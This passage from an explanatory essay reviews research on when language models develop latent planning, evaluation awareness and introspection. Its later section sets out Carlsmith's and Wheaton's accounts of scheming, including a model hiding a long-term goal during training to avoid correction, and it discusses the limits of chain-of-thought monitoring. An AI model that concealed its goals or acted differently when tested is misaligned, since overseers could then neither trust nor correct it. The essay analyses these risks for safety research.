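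The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters have parts of the same mechanism. Boosting their planning features also made them produce "an", and far fewer of these features were active when the models failed than when they succeeded. Using a score threshold to decide when this ability appears would therefore give too late a date.

### Getting the sum right and the verb wrong

Of these experiments, the second task comes closest to comparing reasoning with planning. A typical prompt is "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". The model should continue with "is 1", so it has to do the subtraction before it can choose the verb. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters failed whenever the right verb was "is", and the one with 4 billion did slightly worse than chance. Those with 8 billion or more got every case right.

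Hanna and Ameisen then supplied the verb themselves and checked the number that followed. Every model got the number right after the correct verb, and the small models always or almost always got it right even after the wrong one, writing things like "there are 1 dog". So the small models could do the subtraction, but the answer had no useful effect on their choice of verb. In this family, then, the arithmetic works in smaller models than the planning does. This task also weakens the idea that the models are only producing long words, because "is 1 dog" is much less likely to be a stock phrase than "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant".

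Small models might instead be failing at grammar. If a model is not very sensitive to the error in "are 1", it gains little by choosing "is" in advance. The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters were clearly sensitive to such errors, because when given the wrong verb they often changed the number to match it and got the sum wrong. But the 8-billion-parameter model chose its verbs perfectly without showing this drop in arithmetic. A model therefore doesn't need to be highly sensitive to mismatched verbs to choose the right one, though weak grammar may still explain some of the smaller models' failures.

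Here, reasoning does appear in smaller models than planning does, but both abilities are very simple. The reasoning is single-digit subtraction, and the plan reaches one word ahead. This doesn't show that a model able to prove theorems will need to be several times larger before it can run a company.

### Rhymes

Poetry gives a model more room to plan. In 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the first causal evidence of latent planning in a language model, on the research site Transformer Circuits Thread. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In their example, the model completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

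Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude wrote any of the second line. They also activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the words "like a". When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle changed as well as the end. The example therefore meets both conditions.

The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and 70% of the new lines ended in the inserted word. Some of these lines led naturally to that word, such as "Upon the meadow's verdant green", but others did not. In a verse about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", which looks like forward planning with very little backward planning.

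Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in Qwen-3 and mostly didn't find it. They gave the models 985 opening lines, and the 14-billion-parameter model produced a rhyme about 60% of the time. It wrote most of the second line with little sign of a plan. As the line neared its end, features that mark an approaching line ending became active and drew the model's attention back to the end of the first line. The model then copied the rhyme sound forward and used it to choose the last word.

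The researchers tested for backward planning by changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But with the last word removed, the new second lines were no easier to finish with that rhyme than the original lines were, which suggests the models hadn't written them to lead up to it. The model did sometimes set up a short phrase, such as "in the night", to end on "night". But when the researchers used features like these to steer the 14-billion-parameter model towards particular words in children's stories, only about 10% of the results contained the word, made sense and had adapted the text before it.

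In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a much broader conclusion, that implicit planning is universal among the 23 open models they tested. The models came from four families and had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Their method needs no transcoders. To turn a rhyme with "sick" into a rhyme with "pain", they averaged a model's activations over many first lines for each rhyme, took the difference, and added it to the activations at one position near the end of a new first line. This usually changed the rhyme. It also changed words in the middle of the second line. For example, one line that had ended in "sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

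The test for backward planning was to delete the first line of a couplet and the last word of the second line, then ask the model to finish what was left. Every model returned to the original rhyme more often than chance. Some of that may come from the subject of the poem, since a line about a bird could end in "sing" even if nothing has to rhyme with "wing". The changes in the middle of the line are harder to explain if the model never looks ahead.

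The two studies reach different conclusions partly because they use different standards. Maar and colleagues count any effect above chance as evidence of planning, whereas Hanna and Ameisen required reliable success, or a line that fit the new rhyme better than the old line did. Where the researchers intervene also matters. Changing the activations on the last word of the first line is a bit like editing the poem, so it would also affect a model that doesn't plan and only retrieves the rhyme at the end of the second line.

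Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore compared the last word of a line with the line break that follows it, in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Probes could often detect the coming rhyme at the line break, and more easily in larger models. They then took activations from a prompt that ended in a different word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and substituted them at each position in turn. Replacing the activations at the line break changed the rhyme 67% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but no more than 7% of the time in the other 13 models. In all but the smallest of those 13, replacing the activations at the last word worked better, usually much better.

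In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme information moves from the last word to the line break about halfway through the network. Five *attention heads*, components that carry information between positions, account for about 90% of the effect. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters doesn't do this, so size alone can't produce it, and Ma and Rui don't know what does. They used only five pairs of prompts and measured the final rhyme without checking whether the rest of the line led up to it.

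How large a model has to be before it plans thus depends heavily on the test:

| Test | Smallest model that passes |
|---|---|
| Steering changes a rhyme or answer and the words before it (Maar and colleagues) | 1 billion parameters |
| The model reliably chooses "is" for an answer of 1 (Hanna and Ameisen) | 8 billion |
| The model reliably chooses "an" (Hanna and Ameisen) | 14 billion |
| The line break controls the coming rhyme (Ma and Rui) | 27 billion, in one family only |

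If someone compared the first of these with a hard mathematics test, planning would seem to come long before reasoning, but if they used the last instead, some kinds of reasoning would come first. Neither comparison would reveal much about general planning.

### How many steps ahead?

These tasks require the model to look ahead to one word. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures how many connected steps a model can work out before it writes anything. It uses *star graphs*, in which several paths of equal length lead outward from one starting point. The model is given all the links, the start and a target at the end of one path, and has to name the first point after the start on the path to that target.

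For example, suppose three paths lead from point 5:

- 5 → 2 → 9 → 4
- 5 → 7 → 1 → 8
- 5 → 3 → 6 → 0

If the target is 8, the answer is 7. Nothing about 7 distinguishes it from 2 or 3, so the model has to trace the connection, for instance by working back from 8 to 1 and then from 1 to 7. This graph has a depth of three. Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs of a single depth and rewarded only the final answer, so it couldn't learn the method on easier cases first. They counted a model as successful if it did detectably better than guessing, which is a low bar.

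A tiny network with 1.6 million parameters reached a depth of three. GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which are at least thousands of times larger, reached five after similar training. GPT-5.4, which outsiders can't train in this way, reached seven with a few solved examples in its prompt. Larger models were much better at handling many paths but only slightly better at handling long ones.

Planning depth seems to be limited more by what models learn in training than by what the network can compute. Models trained on graphs of depth six never did better than guessing, but some trained on shallower graphs could solve graphs of up to depth eight. Earlier work had also shown that small networks can handle at least 15 steps when trained on a mixture of easy and hard cases. Similarly, in the odd-or-even experiment by Michaud and colleagues, networks learned a composite task only if the training data also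 contained its parts. A developer could probably get some deeper hidden planning by choosing the training problems carefully.

When Xu and colleagues let a model write out its steps, it learned to solve graphs of depth 20, the deepest they tried, after only 20 training updates. This is encouraging for *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which people or other AIs read a model's written reasoning to look for harmful plans. If models can't do long planning without writing out the steps, a monitor can read those steps.

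It is much less reassuring about how soon general planning will arrive. An agent that writes notes to itself can make plans far longer than seven steps, even if its latent planning is shallow. The experiment also removes every clue that might help, while in a real project a planner can often tell which first steps are more promising without tracing each one to the end. OpenAI has also released stronger models since GPT-5.4, including the GPT-6.2 Astra that ran some of Andon Labs' shops, and their ceiling may be higher.

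### A Sokoban player that learned to plan

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining may give models little reason to plan. If a model predicts "a" where the text has "an accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the model never has to continue from its own mistake. In reinforcement learning, it does have to continue from its mistakes, which might make planning more valuable. They offer this only as a hypothesis, but an experiment with a much simpler system shows that reinforcement learning can produce planning.

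In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network is *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no separate simulator for trying out moves. It learned from about 250 million moves.

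The researchers would call this planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

The researchers used probes to look for plans inside the network. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it again and from which direction, and another predicted whether the player would push a box off it and which way. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had already computed much of what it was going to do. When drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

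The network changed its routes as it computed. In some levels it began with an obvious route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one. It also seemed to extend routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. When the player had to stand still for the first five moves, which gave the network more time to compute, the network's early plans became better predictions of what it later did.

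To test whether the plans affected behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The player normally took the short one. They then altered the activations for particular squares to represent "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Depending on which layer they altered, the player took the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, compared with about 30% with random alterations of the same size. Making the player push a box along the long route was harder, with success rates of 56% to 81%, compared with 4% to 32% for random alterations. This shows that the plans control behaviour, but because the researchers kept the "never" signal in place on every move, it doesn't show that the player would have stuck to a new plan without continued intervention.

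Bush and colleagues also saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. At each one, they measured how well the probes could read the plans and how many extra puzzles the player could solve if it first stood still for five moves. The two rose together, and the player began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once its plans were fairly well formed. Many things improve during training, so this correlation would be weak evidence by itself, but together with the altered routes it makes a good case that the extra time helps by improving the plans.

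This is planning in a much fuller sense than writing "an" before "accountant", because the network compares alternatives and revises its choice. It also gives some support to Yudkowsky's view of hard problems. Training rewarded the network only for solving puzzles, and it learned to plan because planning is a good way to solve them.

But the plans are entirely about boxes and squares. The network could handle extra boxes or walls that appeared partway through a level, and the researchers found signs of planning in a similar network that plays a simple version of Pac-Man. By the definitions used here, this is still domain reasoning, like that of a chess engine. We also can't tell from the checkpoints whether reasoning came before planning, because the two can hardly be separated in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment is still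 an open question.

### Procedures first, then strategy?

Language models trained on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning may improve first at procedures and then mainly at strategy. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, followed eight models through such training and described two overlapping phases. The models first became reliable at procedures such as arithmetic and substitution. After that, most of the improvement came from better strategy, meaning better choices about which approach to try and when to abandon it. The researchers think this explains why models sometimes seem to learn suddenly to check their work, and why their solutions get longer.

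Everything here depends on how the researchers tell strategy from procedure. They divided the words in a solution into *planning tokens* and *execution tokens*, using an automatic method:

1. Collect phrases of three to five words from a large number of correct solutions.
2. Group phrases that have similar meanings, such as different ways of suggesting another approach.
3. Keep the 20% of groups that occur in the most solutions.

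Words in the remaining phrases count as planning tokens, and all other words count as execution tokens. The rationale is that strategic phrases are reusable, so they should appear in solutions to many different problems, while a phrase like "add 5 to both sides" should not.

Some of the phrases clearly express strategy, such as "let's try a different angle" and "this approach isn't working". But the published list also includes "but", "so", "now", "okay" and "since". These words are common in every kind of mathematical writing, and "so" introduces the result of a calculation at least as often as a plan. Wang and colleagues checked the list by removing 30% of it at random, and their curves hardly changed. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few particular phrases, but not that the list picks out planning, because a random 70% of a list that is too broad will also be too broad.

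For the first phase, their evidence is that models quickly became more confident about execution tokens. For the second, it is a rise in what they call *semantic entropy*, which measures how varied the strategic phrases are. If $p_i$ is the share of all strategic phrases that are phrase $i$, it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A model that uses four phrases equally often has an entropy of 2. If it uses one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each, the entropy is about 1.36. Higher entropy means that the model spreads its use more widely across phrases. It doesn't mean that the model makes better plans, or even more of them, since a model could learn to write "wait", "hold on" and "alternatively" without changing how it solves problems.

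Two other results are more persuasive. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the reasons for wrong answers, and found that planning and strategy mistakes fell more than other mistakes. This result doesn't rely on the list of phrases. But in one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, the other mistakes didn't fall at all, which doesn't fit well with the claim that models master procedures first. The researchers suspect that the model's procedures did improve, but that bad strategies still kept it from reaching the right answers.

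They also changed the training to put more weight on planning tokens. In the usual method, each token in a solution receives a score $A$, which is the solution's reward minus the average reward for several attempts at the same problem. For planning tokens, they changed this to $A + 0.2|A|$. If half the attempts succeed and a correct answer earns 1, a planning token's score rises from 0.5 to 0.6 in a correct solution and from −0.5 to −0.4 in a wrong one. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, this raised one Qwen3 model's score from 68.5 to 73.1, while a Llama model's score fell from 8.9 to 8.3.

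Most of the models improved on most of the tests, so these phrases seem to matter. But the change makes them more common whether or not they helped, and models may benefit from anything that makes them write longer solutions and reconsider. The main comparisons don't include a version that boosts equally common words with no strategic role, which would help show whether the strategic role matters.

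The order also varies between models. In both models that process images, and in some text models that were already strong, the first phase was very short or missing. Llama-3.1-8B went through the first phase but never reached the second, and its performance eventually got worse. These results fit the rule that strategy helps only once a model can carry out the steps, but they also mean that the order depends on what the model learned earlier. Both phases take place within mathematics. Deciding to try a substitution is part of domain reasoning, and getting better at it won't necessarily make a model better at tasks outside mathematics, such as dealing with a supplier.

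*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), describes work that divides this kind of training into two stages. In one account, solutions first get shorter while models learn basic skills, then get longer as they learn to connect them. A theoretical explanation is that early training mostly reinforces moves the model already makes often and that work fairly well. The best moves may be rare at first, so the model has to keep trying for a long time before it finds them and training can reinforce them.

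Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches models new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. A base model that solves a problem in 5% of its attempts will solve it at least once in 100 attempts more than 99% of the time. Some studies found that, with enough attempts, base models catch up with the versions trained with reinforcement learning. Others found solutions that the base model never produced, especially when earlier training had supplied the component skills. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that base models already have internal representations for backtracking. If so, a strategy that seems to emerge late in training may have been available since pretraining, and the two phases would be better evidence of when models start using strategies than of when they acquire them.

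### Planning learned piece by piece

General planning would need methods that carry over from one kind of situation to another. Hanna and Ameisen studied several tasks in the same models and think the planning they found is piecemeal. The features that lead to "an accountant" and those that produce a rhyme belong to different mechanisms. In their view, a model learns to plan for a particular task if the task is common and important enough in its training and the model has enough capacity.

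Their results in other languages fit this. In Spanish, the models had to choose "el" or "la" to match the noun that came next, much like choosing "a" or "an". Even the larger models got "la" right no more than 60% of the time, and few planning features were active. In Chinese, which the Qwen models handle much better, the researchers tested ten sentences that needed a particular measure word before a noun, like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When they replaced the features for one noun with those for another, the weakest model produced the new noun's measure word in about 20% of cases and the best model in 52%.

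Post-training also made a difference. Base models were slightly better than the instruction-trained versions at choosing "an", but only the instruction-trained versions became reliable at choosing "is", even though the base models could also do the subtraction. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that "an accountant" resembles ordinary text, whereas the sentences about dogs involve mathematics, which developers emphasise in post-training. So even when models plan only one word ahead, the order in which abilities appear depends partly on what developers train for.

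In all of these experiments, the task also set the goal, which was to find a rhyme, reach a point on a graph, put boxes on targets or answer a mathematics problem. The researchers knew roughly what kind of plan to look for. None of the models had to decide what to aim for next in an unfamiliar situation. Only the Sokoban network, which can't do anything except play the game, clearly revised a plan inside its activations.

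Better evidence of general planning would be a single mechanism that represents the goal in two unrelated tasks, so that altering it changes both how a model writes a program and how it plans a trip. Hanna and Ameisen could trace mechanisms only in models with up to 14 billion parameters, because they had no transcoders for larger Qwen-3 models. If a shared mechanism appears only in larger models, their experiments would have missed it.

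## When models come to know their own situation

A model that knows people are training and testing it could behave well only until it has a chance to do something else. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a *schemer* if it tries to do well in training as part of a plan to gain power for itself or other AIs. A schemer needs both situational awareness and a goal that gives it a reason to wait, and the danger depends partly on which of these develops first.

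### Goals before awareness, or after

Carlsmith defines an *episode* as the period whose results can affect a model's training. If a model has five minutes to solve a math problem and the reward depends only on its answer, the episode lasts five minutes. A *beyond-episode goal* is a goal about what happens after the episode ends.

Suppose a developer trains a model to collect gold coins in a series of games. The model might learn the goal of maximizing coins in the current game, or of maximizing coins over all time. If it doesn't know that there are other games, both goals lead to the same behaviour. The developer can tell them apart by offering a choice between a few coins now and many later. A model with the second goal will wait for the larger number, and training can then correct it. But if that model understands that it is in training, it may take the few coins now, because waiting would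 reveal its goal and lead the developer to change it.

Carlsmith is therefore more optimistic about removing long-term goals that form before situational awareness, though he says success would depend on how varied and thorough the training is. He also describes an AI scientist that gains this awareness before it forms such goals. It understands how its training works but doesn't act on this knowledge. Its goals keep changing, and eventually it wants to understand as much about the universe as it can, by which time it knows enough to hide this goal.

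Training might also give a model longer-term goals directly, since a schemer may earn more reward than a model that openly pursues a slightly wrong goal. This too would require the model to be aware of its own situation first. Carlsmith is unsure whether it could happen, because training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the reward. He compares the process to adjusting the synapses of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family until he cares about the distant future instead.

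Wheaton (2023), in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, argues that ordinary training will produce these properties in a safe order. (Deceptive alignment is roughly what Carlsmith calls scheming.) His argument adds another ingredient, the model's understanding of what its developers want:

1. Pretraining text contains a great deal about following instructions and behaving ethically, so a model understands these ideas before it has any real goals.
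2. Fine-tuning then only has to make the model pursue something it already represents. It has no reason to build a substitute goal, and if one does form, training can correct it while the model still has no reason to hide it.
3. Long-term goals come last, because teaching them probably requires training over long periods.

Wheaton and Carlsmith agree that a model without long-term goals has little reason to scheme, even if it knows its situation. They differ more about what happens later. A model whose present goals have been corrected could still form a long-term goal afterwards, as Carlsmith's scientist does. Wheaton expects developers to train for long-term goals deliberately, so his argument depends on the model having the right goals by then.

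He also claims that pretraining is very unlikely to produce situational awareness, because most web text contains nothing about the model that is learning from it, and knowing that it is a model wouldn't help it predict the next word. Experiments can at least partly test this claim.

### What a test of awareness measures

Much of the evidence comes from the Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024), which covers seven components of situational awareness. Researchers often use a subset of 400 short texts, half from tests and half from ordinary use, known as deployment. One is a request for a lecture on the critical path method, a technique for scheduling projects. *AwarenessBench* (2026) draws on the dataset for 1,200 questions in which a model judges its own stage of development, such as training, evaluation or deployment.

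A model can answer such questions well without knowing much about itself. The 2026 review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted. Scores on the dataset correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so they may partly reflect general ability. A model that recognises a public benchmark may only be remembering it. The review also gives considerable weight to a well-designed 2025 study by Phuong and colleagues, in which models failed situational awareness tasks.

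Researchers usually report how well a model separates tests from ordinary use as an *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose that a model or a probe gives every text a score $s$ for how much it seems like a test. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of ordinary use, with ties counting as half:

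$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{use}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{use}}).$$

If three tests score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two ordinary requests score 0.5 and 0.2, there are six ways to pair a test with an ordinary request. The test has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A model that calls everything a test also gets 0.5, because it gives every text the same score.

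### Does awareness grow with size?

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size, following a power law, in models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer of each model, they built a probe from the average difference between its activations on test prompts and on ordinary ones, using 203 pairs. They then tested the probes on the 400 texts and kept the AUROC from each model's best layer. The distance of this AUROC from 0.5 grew with model size, and they suggest that researchers could use the trend to forecast awareness in larger models. The power law must eventually stop holding, though, because that distance can't exceed 0.5.

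Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, found a much weaker effect of size. They had 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters judge whether conversations came from tests or from ordinary use. Models with up to 2 billion parameters did little better than chance. The best, a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study. On average, a model with ten times as many parameters scored only about 0.07 higher.

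Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, mattered more. Within a model family, it added between 0.05 and 0.17. Each tenfold increase in size added 0.07, so matching that gain through size alone would take a model roughly 5 to 270 times larger.

The two studies can disagree because Chaudhary and colleagues used probes, which show what a researcher can read from a model's activations, while Nayan and colleagues measured what the model could report when asked. Chaudhary and colleagues also tested only instruction-tuned models, so they couldn't have seen the effect of instruction tuning.

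Some of Chaudhary and colleagues' choices also make a rise with size easier to find. They measure how far each probe's AUROC is from 0.5, so 0.3 counts the same as 0.7, even though a probe with an AUROC of 0.3 mostly ranks the texts the wrong way round. Larger models usually have more layers, so at least one layer is more likely to do well by luck. Awareness didn't rise with size in the Qwen 2.5 models, which they left out of their main analysis because the models behaved oddly and may have seen benchmark questions in training.

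Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, put the Qwen models back in and found no sign that they had simply memorised the 400 texts. He tested 11 models from three families, with both probes and direct questions. Some of his results were:

| Model | Best probe (AUROC) | Correct when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.873 | 51% |
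| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 77% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 51% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 62% |

In Gemma 2, both measures fall as the models get larger, and in Qwen 2.5 they go up and down. The smallest Llama model has the strongest internal signal but answers at chance, perhaps partly because it is bad at following instructions (only 60% of its answers were usable). Manek tested only two or three sizes in two of his model families, and his Gemma models are a generation older than those Chaudhary and colleagues used. His results count against a single law relating awareness to size in all models, but they don't show that awareness never rises with size.

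They also conflict with the idea that awareness appears only above 2 billion parameters. The smaller Gemma 2 model was the best of the 11 at answering the question, but models of that size were near chance on the conversations that Nayan and colleagues used. The wording of the question also matters. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that using the same prompts for every model family can lower a model's AUROC by up to 0.08, about the same as the effect Nayan and colleagues found for a tenfold difference in size.

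### Format or context?

A small model may recognise a test only by its format. Multiple-choice options are a strong clue, and a model can learn to detect them without understanding what a test is for.

Nayan and colleagues checked this with 5,733 prompts that separated format from purpose, so that some tests looked like casual conversation and some ordinary requests looked like benchmark questions. The best AUROC fell to 0.622. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 0.644 to 0.491. Much of these two models' apparent awareness was a response to format, since they nearly always recognised tests in benchmark format but also called nearly every ordinary request in that format a test.

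Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six models to classify prompts and explain their answers, then had a larger model sort the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the reasons concerned formatting or obviously artificial details, such as made-up websites. In models with around 12 billion parameters, that share fell to about 60%, and about 35% of the reasons involved remembering a benchmark or working out why someone would ask such a question.

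A model's explanation may not be the real reason for its answer, and larger models are probably better at inventing good explanations. But Singh and Chaudhary also estimated how much each token contributed to the answer in two Phi-3 models. The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal in the smaller model and about 45% in the larger one. This supports the idea that larger models use more of the context, though the evidence is from only one pair. Also, a model that remembers a benchmark is not much closer to self-knowledge than one that notices the benchmark's format.

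If larger models do work out from context that they are in a test, better reasoning might itself make them aware of their situation. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) argues that it will, because logic applies to any subject, including the model itself. In one of its examples, models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases rewards on people's preferences, give answers that people prefer. A model notices that its own answers are like this and concludes that it probably had this training.

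The paper presents this as a deduction, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a model might give such answers for another reason. It is still a reasonable guess, and a good reasoner could make many guesses like it. If the argument is right, a model that is excellent at proofs but poor at planning could learn a lot about its situation.

So far, little evidence supports this. Nayan and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with step-by-step reasoning turned on and off, and the AUROC changed by less than 0.015 in each comparison. The models are small and the task needs little reasoning, so the result is weaker evidence about a system that can find new algorithms.

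### From base model to reasoner

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studies when evaluation awareness appears during training in the Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It compares the base model with versions saved after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and the reinforcement learning that produces the final reasoning model.

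The researchers built their probes from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then tested the probes on real conversations from the WildChat collection and on questions from MASK, a test of honesty. The probes could already separate the WildChat conversations from the MASK questions in the base models. They did considerably better after supervised fine-tuning, and later training made little difference.

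The direction the probes found in the activations also changed during supervised fine-tuning, then stayed nearly the same. Two directions have a cosine similarity of 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The similarity between the base model's direction and those of the later versions was 0.72 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger one. Among the later versions, it was at least 0.998.

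This is weak evidence against Wheaton's claim about pretraining. A model has to distinguish between many kinds of writing to predict web text well, and benchmark questions differ from chat messages in topic, style and length. A base model can represent this difference without representing that somebody is testing *it*. The wording of the 16 pairs makes it less likely that the probes detect only style, but the results on these pairs show that the base model has information about tests in general, not that it applies this information to itself. Heidari and colleagues also had no checkpoints from during pretraining, so they can't say when the signal first appeared.

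They measured separately how often a model's written output suggested that it was in a test. Another model, GPT-5.4, judged three answers to each of 1,000 MASK questions. These are the percentages of answers with at least a weak sign of awareness:

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Preference optimisation | 2.5% | 3.8% |
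| Final reasoning model | 3.2% | 6.1% |

Every question came from a test, and the probes could usually detect this, but the models seldom said so. The probe's score for a question also only weakly predicted whether the model would mention a test in its answer.

However, these rates depend on how the judge scored the answers. For these figures, it used a scale from 0 to 3 and had to give the lower score in uncertain cases. When Heidari and colleagues had it use a scale from 0 to 100 instead, 9% and 15% of the base models' answers scored above 0, compared with between 57% and 67% at every later stage. The main rise came at supervised fine-tuning on both scales, so the timing is more reliable than the amounts.

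Reinforcement learning may further increase how often models mention being in a test. Heidari and colleagues cite work on Olmo 3 by Bharadwaj and Kirk, who found that the model hardly ever did this during pretraining. Such mentions became much more common with supervised fine-tuning, less common with preference optimisation, and more common again with reinforcement learning. Other researchers found that extending only the reinforcement learning roughly doubled the rate.

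At least one stronger model shows a similar change. According to *EvalDetectBench*, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning that it was in a test in 20% of cases to 80% over its training. When a model writes out its reasoning, part of such a rise may come from writing more, which gives it more chances to mention a test.

### Noticing a change in its own activations

A model might also be able to detect something about its own internal state, and this ability seems to appear later. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) added the activation pattern associated with a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations while it was working, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

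Naming the injected concept isn't very impressive, because adding a pattern for "bread" makes the word "bread" more likely. Detecting that something has changed is harder. The model has to report a change more often when researchers have injected a concept than when they haven't.

The base version of Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters couldn't detect injected concepts. It reported a concept in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one. The post-trained version detected only about 11% of the injections at one setting, but raised no false alarms.

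Publicly available versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 model show when the ability appears. After supervised fine-tuning, the model was 11.5 percentage points less likely to report a concept when there was one than when there was none. After preference optimisation, it was 9.8 points more likely to, and false alarms had nearly disappeared. The ability is still weak, since the model detected and correctly named the concept in only 3.5% of trials.

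Macar and colleagues then gave the fine-tuned model different kinds of extra training to find out what made the difference:

| Extra training | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| Preference optimisation | +14.4 points |
| Imitating only the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Preference pairs in random order | +0.6 |
| Preference pairs reversed | −21.8 |

The comparison between a better and a worse answer seems to matter, since the better answer alone didn't help. The subject of the answers mattered much less, since the ability still appeared when the researchers left out each subject in turn. It isn't clear why comparing answers to ordinary requests should help a model detect changes in its activations.

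Macar and colleagues also applied preference optimisation directly to the base model, and it again produced a difference, of 8.4 points. This form of awareness therefore doesn't require supervised fine-tuning, and a developer who skipped that step could make it appear earlier. In this case, the order in which abilities appear depends at least partly on the order of training.

Post-training can also hide some of the ability. It teaches models to refuse certain requests, and it may also teach them to deny having thoughts. Removing the activation pattern associated with refusal from Gemma 3 raised detection from 11% to 64% and false alarms from 0% to 7%. Judging by the model's ordinary answers could therefore date the ability's emergence too late. But the base model often answered yes and was no more likely to do so when there was something to detect, so reluctance alone doesn't explain its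 failure.

Another form of self-recognition may depend on post-training. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models recognise and react to text they have generated.

### Knowing whether it knows

A more basic kind of self-knowledge appears during pretraining, in quite small models. In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) gave models unfinished statements about films, songs, cities and football players, such as "The director of the movie Inception is". They trained probes to predict, before the model wrote anything, whether it could recall the answer.

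They tested the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters at checkpoints 5,000 steps apart. At the start of training, the probes did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. Their accuracy then rose early and soon levelled off, although it improved more gradually on facts not used to train the probes.

The signal needs a minimum size of model. With 70 million parameters, the probes were no more accurate than the simple guess. Above that, the effect of size depends on the measure:

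| Pythia model | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the more common outcome | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 82% | 82% | 0.55 |
| 1.4 billion | 83% | 80% | 0.84 |
| 12 billion | 79% | 67% | 0.85 |

The model with 1.4 billion parameters has almost as high an AUROC as the one with 12 billion, but its probes beat the simple guess by only about 3 percentage points, compared with 12 for the larger model. The smaller model can't recall most of the facts, so always predicting failure is usually right.

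Tamoyan and colleagues set a loose standard for recall. Roughly, they counted a fact as known if the right words were among the model's 500 most likely next tokens. A probe might also detect only how famous a film or player is. Fame can't be the whole explanation, at least in one Gemma 2 model, because that model could recall some facts but not others for about half of the names. Still, this ability is narrow, since a model could represent that it knows who directed *Inception* without having any information about what it is or who is training it.

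### Aware, but not yet an agent

These abilities involve more than one kind of awareness. Nayan and colleagues compared their measures of evaluation awareness across models, and only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant. A model can have a strong internal signal but be unable to answer a question about it, or recognise tests but be unable to detect a change in its own activations. Anyone arguing about whether awareness comes before long-term goals therefore has to specify which kind of awareness they mean.

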